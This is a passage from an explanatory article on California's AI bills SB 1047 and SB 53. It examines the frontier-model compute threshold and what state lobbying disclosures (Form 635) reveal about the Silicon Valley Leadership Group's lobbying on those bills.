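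The coalition's second criticism has some merit. As training becomes more efficient, a developer may be able to build a dangerous model with less than 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 would not treat it as a "frontier model", so the developer could release it without the transparency report that the law requires for those models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report safety incidents involving models below that threshold.

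The July version of SB 53 counted computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) as well as the original training run, so a model could cross the threshold after that run. A single model above the threshold would make a company a frontier developer, and the company would have to publish a safety framework if its revenue was high enough. Wiener told the committee that the whistleblower protections would apply to smaller models too.

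So the threshold could identify the right companies and still miss some dangerous models. This is a good reason to lower the threshold or add a test of capabilities, but a much weaker reason to have no law. CalChamber's coalition had suggested using national or international capability benchmarks once they existed.

The September amendments made the problem harder to fix. Under the July version, the Attorney General could have updated the definition of a large developer by regulation from 2027. The coalition objected to that power, and lawmakers removed it. The Department of Technology now has to recommend changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature would have to pass another bill to adopt them.

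## What do the group's state lobbying reports disclose?

SVLG reported lobbying on SB 1047 in the second and third quarters of 2024. Neither report shows which side the group took or how much it spent on the bill. The public bill pages that reproduce these reports do not include the group's 2025 reports, which would show whether it also reported lobbying on SB 53.

### Who has to file, and when

California voters created the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) in 1974 to administer and enforce the state's rules on lobbying and campaign money, according to a California Legislature analysis of SB 1175, a 2026 bill on lobbyist registration. The FPPC writes regulations and manuals, but organizations file their reports with the Secretary of State, who publishes them in a database called Cal-Access. The database is 27 years old, according to another Legislature analysis of the bill.

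The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Rules* defines a "lobbyist employer" as an organization that employs a lobbyist or hires a lobbying firm. A lobbyist employer must file a report on Form 635 every quarter, even if it spent nothing. SVLG filed as a lobbyist employer in 2024, so it must have had at least one lobbyist or lobbying firm.

Under the rules, a "lobbying coalition" is a group of ten or more people or organizations that pool their money to hire a lobbyist, and it must disclose what each member paid into it. Signing the May 2024 letter against SB 1047 with nine other groups did not make SVLG part of such a coalition. As an ordinary employer of lobbyists, SVLG does not have to disclose its members' payments, so its reports can't show which members' dues paid for its lobbying.

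Lobbyist employers must file reports by April 30, July 31, October 31 and January 31, about a month after each quarter ends. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Reports on lobbying from July through September were not due until October 31 of each year, so the public could learn about that lobbying from them only after he had decided.

The penalties for filing late are small. The fine is $10 a day, according to the Fair Political Practices Commission's instructions for the form. The commission can also bring its own case, and in 2026 it listed fines of $425 and $320 for two employers that had each failed to file one report on time.

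### What an employer puts on Form 635

| Part of the form | What the employer reports |
|---|---|
| I | Bills and state agency actions it "actively" lobbied on |
| II | Names of its staff lobbyists, who each complete a report of their own |
| III, section A | Pay and expenses of staff lobbyists |
| III, section B | Payments to each outside lobbying firm |
| III, section C | Meals, gifts and other benefits for officials or their families |
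| III, section D | Other lobbying costs, with details on Form 640 |
| III, section E | Costs of testimony in certain cases before the state's utility regulator |
| IV | Campaign contributions of $100 or more to state politicians |

An employer has "actively" lobbied on a bill if one of its officers or employees, or a firm it hired, communicated directly with an official to influence the bill, or if the employer only instructed them to. Watching a bill does not count. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Quarterly Disclosure Reports* (2019), a chapter of its lobbying manual, also tells filers to leave out bills that died before the quarter began.

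A single conversation with a legislator is enough to get a bill listed in a report, so the listing doesn't show how much the group lobbied on it. Filers can also describe a subject instead of giving a bill number, so a search for "SB 53" could miss a report that only mentions "artificial intelligence".

The form has no field for an employer's position on a bill or for what anyone said to an official, though some filers volunteer their position. The California Land Title Association wrote "Oppose" next to SB 1047 in both the second and third quarters of 2024, according to California Target Book's *AB 1008* (2024), a page that reproduces the lobbying reports mentioning that privacy bill. The association also moved from opposing AB 1008 to neutral between those quarters, a kind of change that most reports don't show. SVLG listed only bill numbers, so the evidence that it opposed SB 1047 comes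 from its letters and its one sentence at a hearing.

SVLG's reports don't show whom it lobbied. Unlike Amazon, SVLG did not list its contacts with the governor's office separately from those with the legislature, so its third-quarter report doesn't show that it asked Newsom for a veto.

The payment sections are more detailed, though they cover only the part of an employer's spending that relates to state lobbying. If a staff lobbyist spends 75% of her time lobbying, the employer reports 75% of her salary but leaves out routine benefits such as health plan contributions. For other employees, the manual's sample memo counts pay only if they spend at least 10% of their working time in a month on lobbying. An executive who signs an occasional letter could easily fall below that threshold, in which case her pay would not be counted.

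Employers must name every outside firm authorized to lobby for them, even one they paid nothing that quarter. "Other payments" include a share of rent and overhead, and the cost of urging other people to contact legislators. An employer like SVLG itemizes each of these payments of $2,500 or more and reports the smaller ones as a lump sum.

### SVLG's reports for 2024 and 2025

Both SVLG reports below appear on California Target Book's *SB 1327* (2024), a page about a bill on tax credits for local news. California Target Book reproduces the list of bills from each employer's report, but not the payment sections. The table omits total payments and lobbying firms because neither is available for any of the eight quarters. "Not found" means that no filing number is available, though SVLG may still have filed a report.

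| Quarter | What was happening to the bill | SVLG's filing number | Bill named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | Wiener introduced SB 1047 | Not found | Unknown |
| April–June 2024 | SVLG signed the May letter and spoke at the June hearing | 2923934 | SB 1047 |
| July–September 2024 | SVLG asked for a veto, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 | 2978818 | SB 1047 |
| October–December 2024 | Nothing, as SB 1047 was dead | Not found | Unknown |
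| January–March 2025 | Wiener introduced SB 53 | Not found | Unknown |
| April–June 2025 | The Senate passed SB 53 | Not found | Unknown |
| July–September 2025 | Wiener expanded SB 53, SVLG appeared as an opponent, and Newsom signed it | Not found | Unknown |
| October–December 2025 | Nothing, as SB 53 was already law | Not found | Unknown |

The two reports are consistent with SVLG's public actions. They are good evidence that SVLG believed it had lobbied on SB 1047 in those six months, because an officer or agent of the filer signs each report under penalty of perjury, but they add little else about the bill.

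SVLG's absence from the page in the first and last quarters of 2024 shows only that it didn't name SB 1327 then. It could still have named SB 1047. The first-quarter report would be worth finding because it could show that SVLG was already lobbying on SB 1047 before its May letter, the group's first known statement on the bill. Meta had started by then, naming SB 1047 in its own report for January to March.

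The report for April to June 2025 could show whether SVLG took an interest in SB 53 before Wiener expanded the bill in July. A mention of the bill would show that it had, but not that it already opposed the bill. The third-quarter report is the most likely to name SB 53, because it covers the period in which SVLG is known to have opposed it.

### Did SVLG use an outside lobbying firm?

Lobbying firms must also name their clients in their own reports, which makes it partly possible to check whether SVLG hired one. California Target Book's SB 1327 page lists more than two dozen payment entries from firms that lobbied on that bill, and none names SVLG as the client. SVLG lobbied on SB 1327 in both quarters, so it probably used its own staff.

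SVLG could still have used an outside firm for SB 1047, because employers often give different bills to different firms. In the third quarter of 2024, Amazon paid Carter, Wetch & Associates $30,000 for lobbying on SB 1327 alone. It paid another firm, Pinnacle Advocacy, $34,500 for lobbying on six bills that included SB 1047 but not SB 1327. If SVLG had a similar arrangement, it would appear in Part III, section B of SVLG's Form 635, not on the SB 1327 page.

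The same form would show who SVLG's registered lobbyists were. CalMatters lists people who testified for SVLG, such as Kris Rosa and Nico Molina in 2025, under the heading "Lobbyist". But it compiles that list from hearings, where people can speak without being registered lobbyists, so Peter Leroe-Muñoz's appearance for SVLG in June 2024 doesn't establish that he was one.

### Why the total can't be divided among the bills

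SVLG's report for the second quarter of 2024 lists 30 bills. Dividing the report's total payments by 30 would not give a reliable figure for SVLG's spending on SB 1047, as a completed sample form in the Fair Political Practices Commission's manual shows.

The sample is for an imaginary trade group, the California Care Providers' Association, that lobbied on five bills and one regulation. Its payments for the quarter were:

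| Type of payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Staff lobbyists | $62,021.04 |
| Lobbying firms | $9,000.00 |
| Benefits for officials and their families | $12,616.80 |
| Other payments | $32,919.12 |
| Total | $116,556.96 |

The total cannot be reliably divided among the six items. An equal split would assign about $19,400 to each, including $1,500 of the lobbying firm's $9,000 fee, but the firm's own report lists only three of the bills, so none of its fee should go to the other three items. More than $10,000 of the benefits were salary and expenses for the spouse of a lawyer at a state agency, which cannot sensibly be assigned to any bill. The staff lobbyists' pay is the largest amount, and the form does not show how they split their time.

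SVLG's list has the same problem with five times as many items. Its known public work on SB 1047 that quarter was signing one letter and speaking briefly at one hearing, which could have cost very little. SVLG may also have spent weeks on private meetings about the bill, and Part I would look the same either way. An average per item could therefore be far too high or far too low for SB 1047.

SVLG's total reported lobbying spending could at most give an upper limit on what it spent on SB 1047, and only for costs that the rules make reportable. For five years, employers must keep a written explanation of how they separate lobbying from other work, along with their other records. They don't file this explanation, and it may not separate one bill from another.

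Meta, which has had a representative on SVLG's board, separately paid the firm Axiom Advisors $32,000 in the second quarter of 2024 and $48,000 in the third for work on several bills, including SB 1047. These payments belong in Meta's reports, not SVLG's, because SVLG did not spend the money.

### Bill numbers can mislead

California reuses its bill numbers in every two-year session, and filers usually give the number without the session. Alzheimer's Los Angeles named "SB 53" in all four of its reports for 2024, according to California Target Book's *SB 1090* (2024). Wiener introduced his SB 53 on January 7, 2025, so the organization was lobbying on a different bill. An earlier SB 53, from 2009, dealt with money from tobacco settlements, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Any mention of SB 53 in SVLG's reports for periods before 2025 therefore refers to a bill other than Wiener's AI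 bill.

A bill can also change its subject within a session. In 2023, renewable energy companies, zoos and water agencies lobbied on AB 1008. By the summer of 2024 it was a consumer privacy bill, and the companies lobbying on it included IBM and Thomson Reuters. SB 53 changed less, but a report that names it for April to June 2025 would still refer to the narrower version from before July.

The opposite problem is that some filers keep listing dead bills. Amazon named SB 1047 in its report for October to December 2024, after the veto. TechEquity Collaborative, an advocacy group, named it in its report for January to March 2025. The list of bills in that report is identical to the one the group filed for July to September 2024, including a bill that appears twice, so the group almost certainly copied the old list.

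SVLG, too, may have copied bills from one report to the next. Its list for the third quarter of 2024 contains all 30 bills from the second quarter, plus six new ones. It could have lobbied on all 30 again, but the repetition makes the later list weaker evidence that it lobbied on any single bill. This matters little for SB 1047, because SVLG asked Newsom to veto it in the middle of that quarter.
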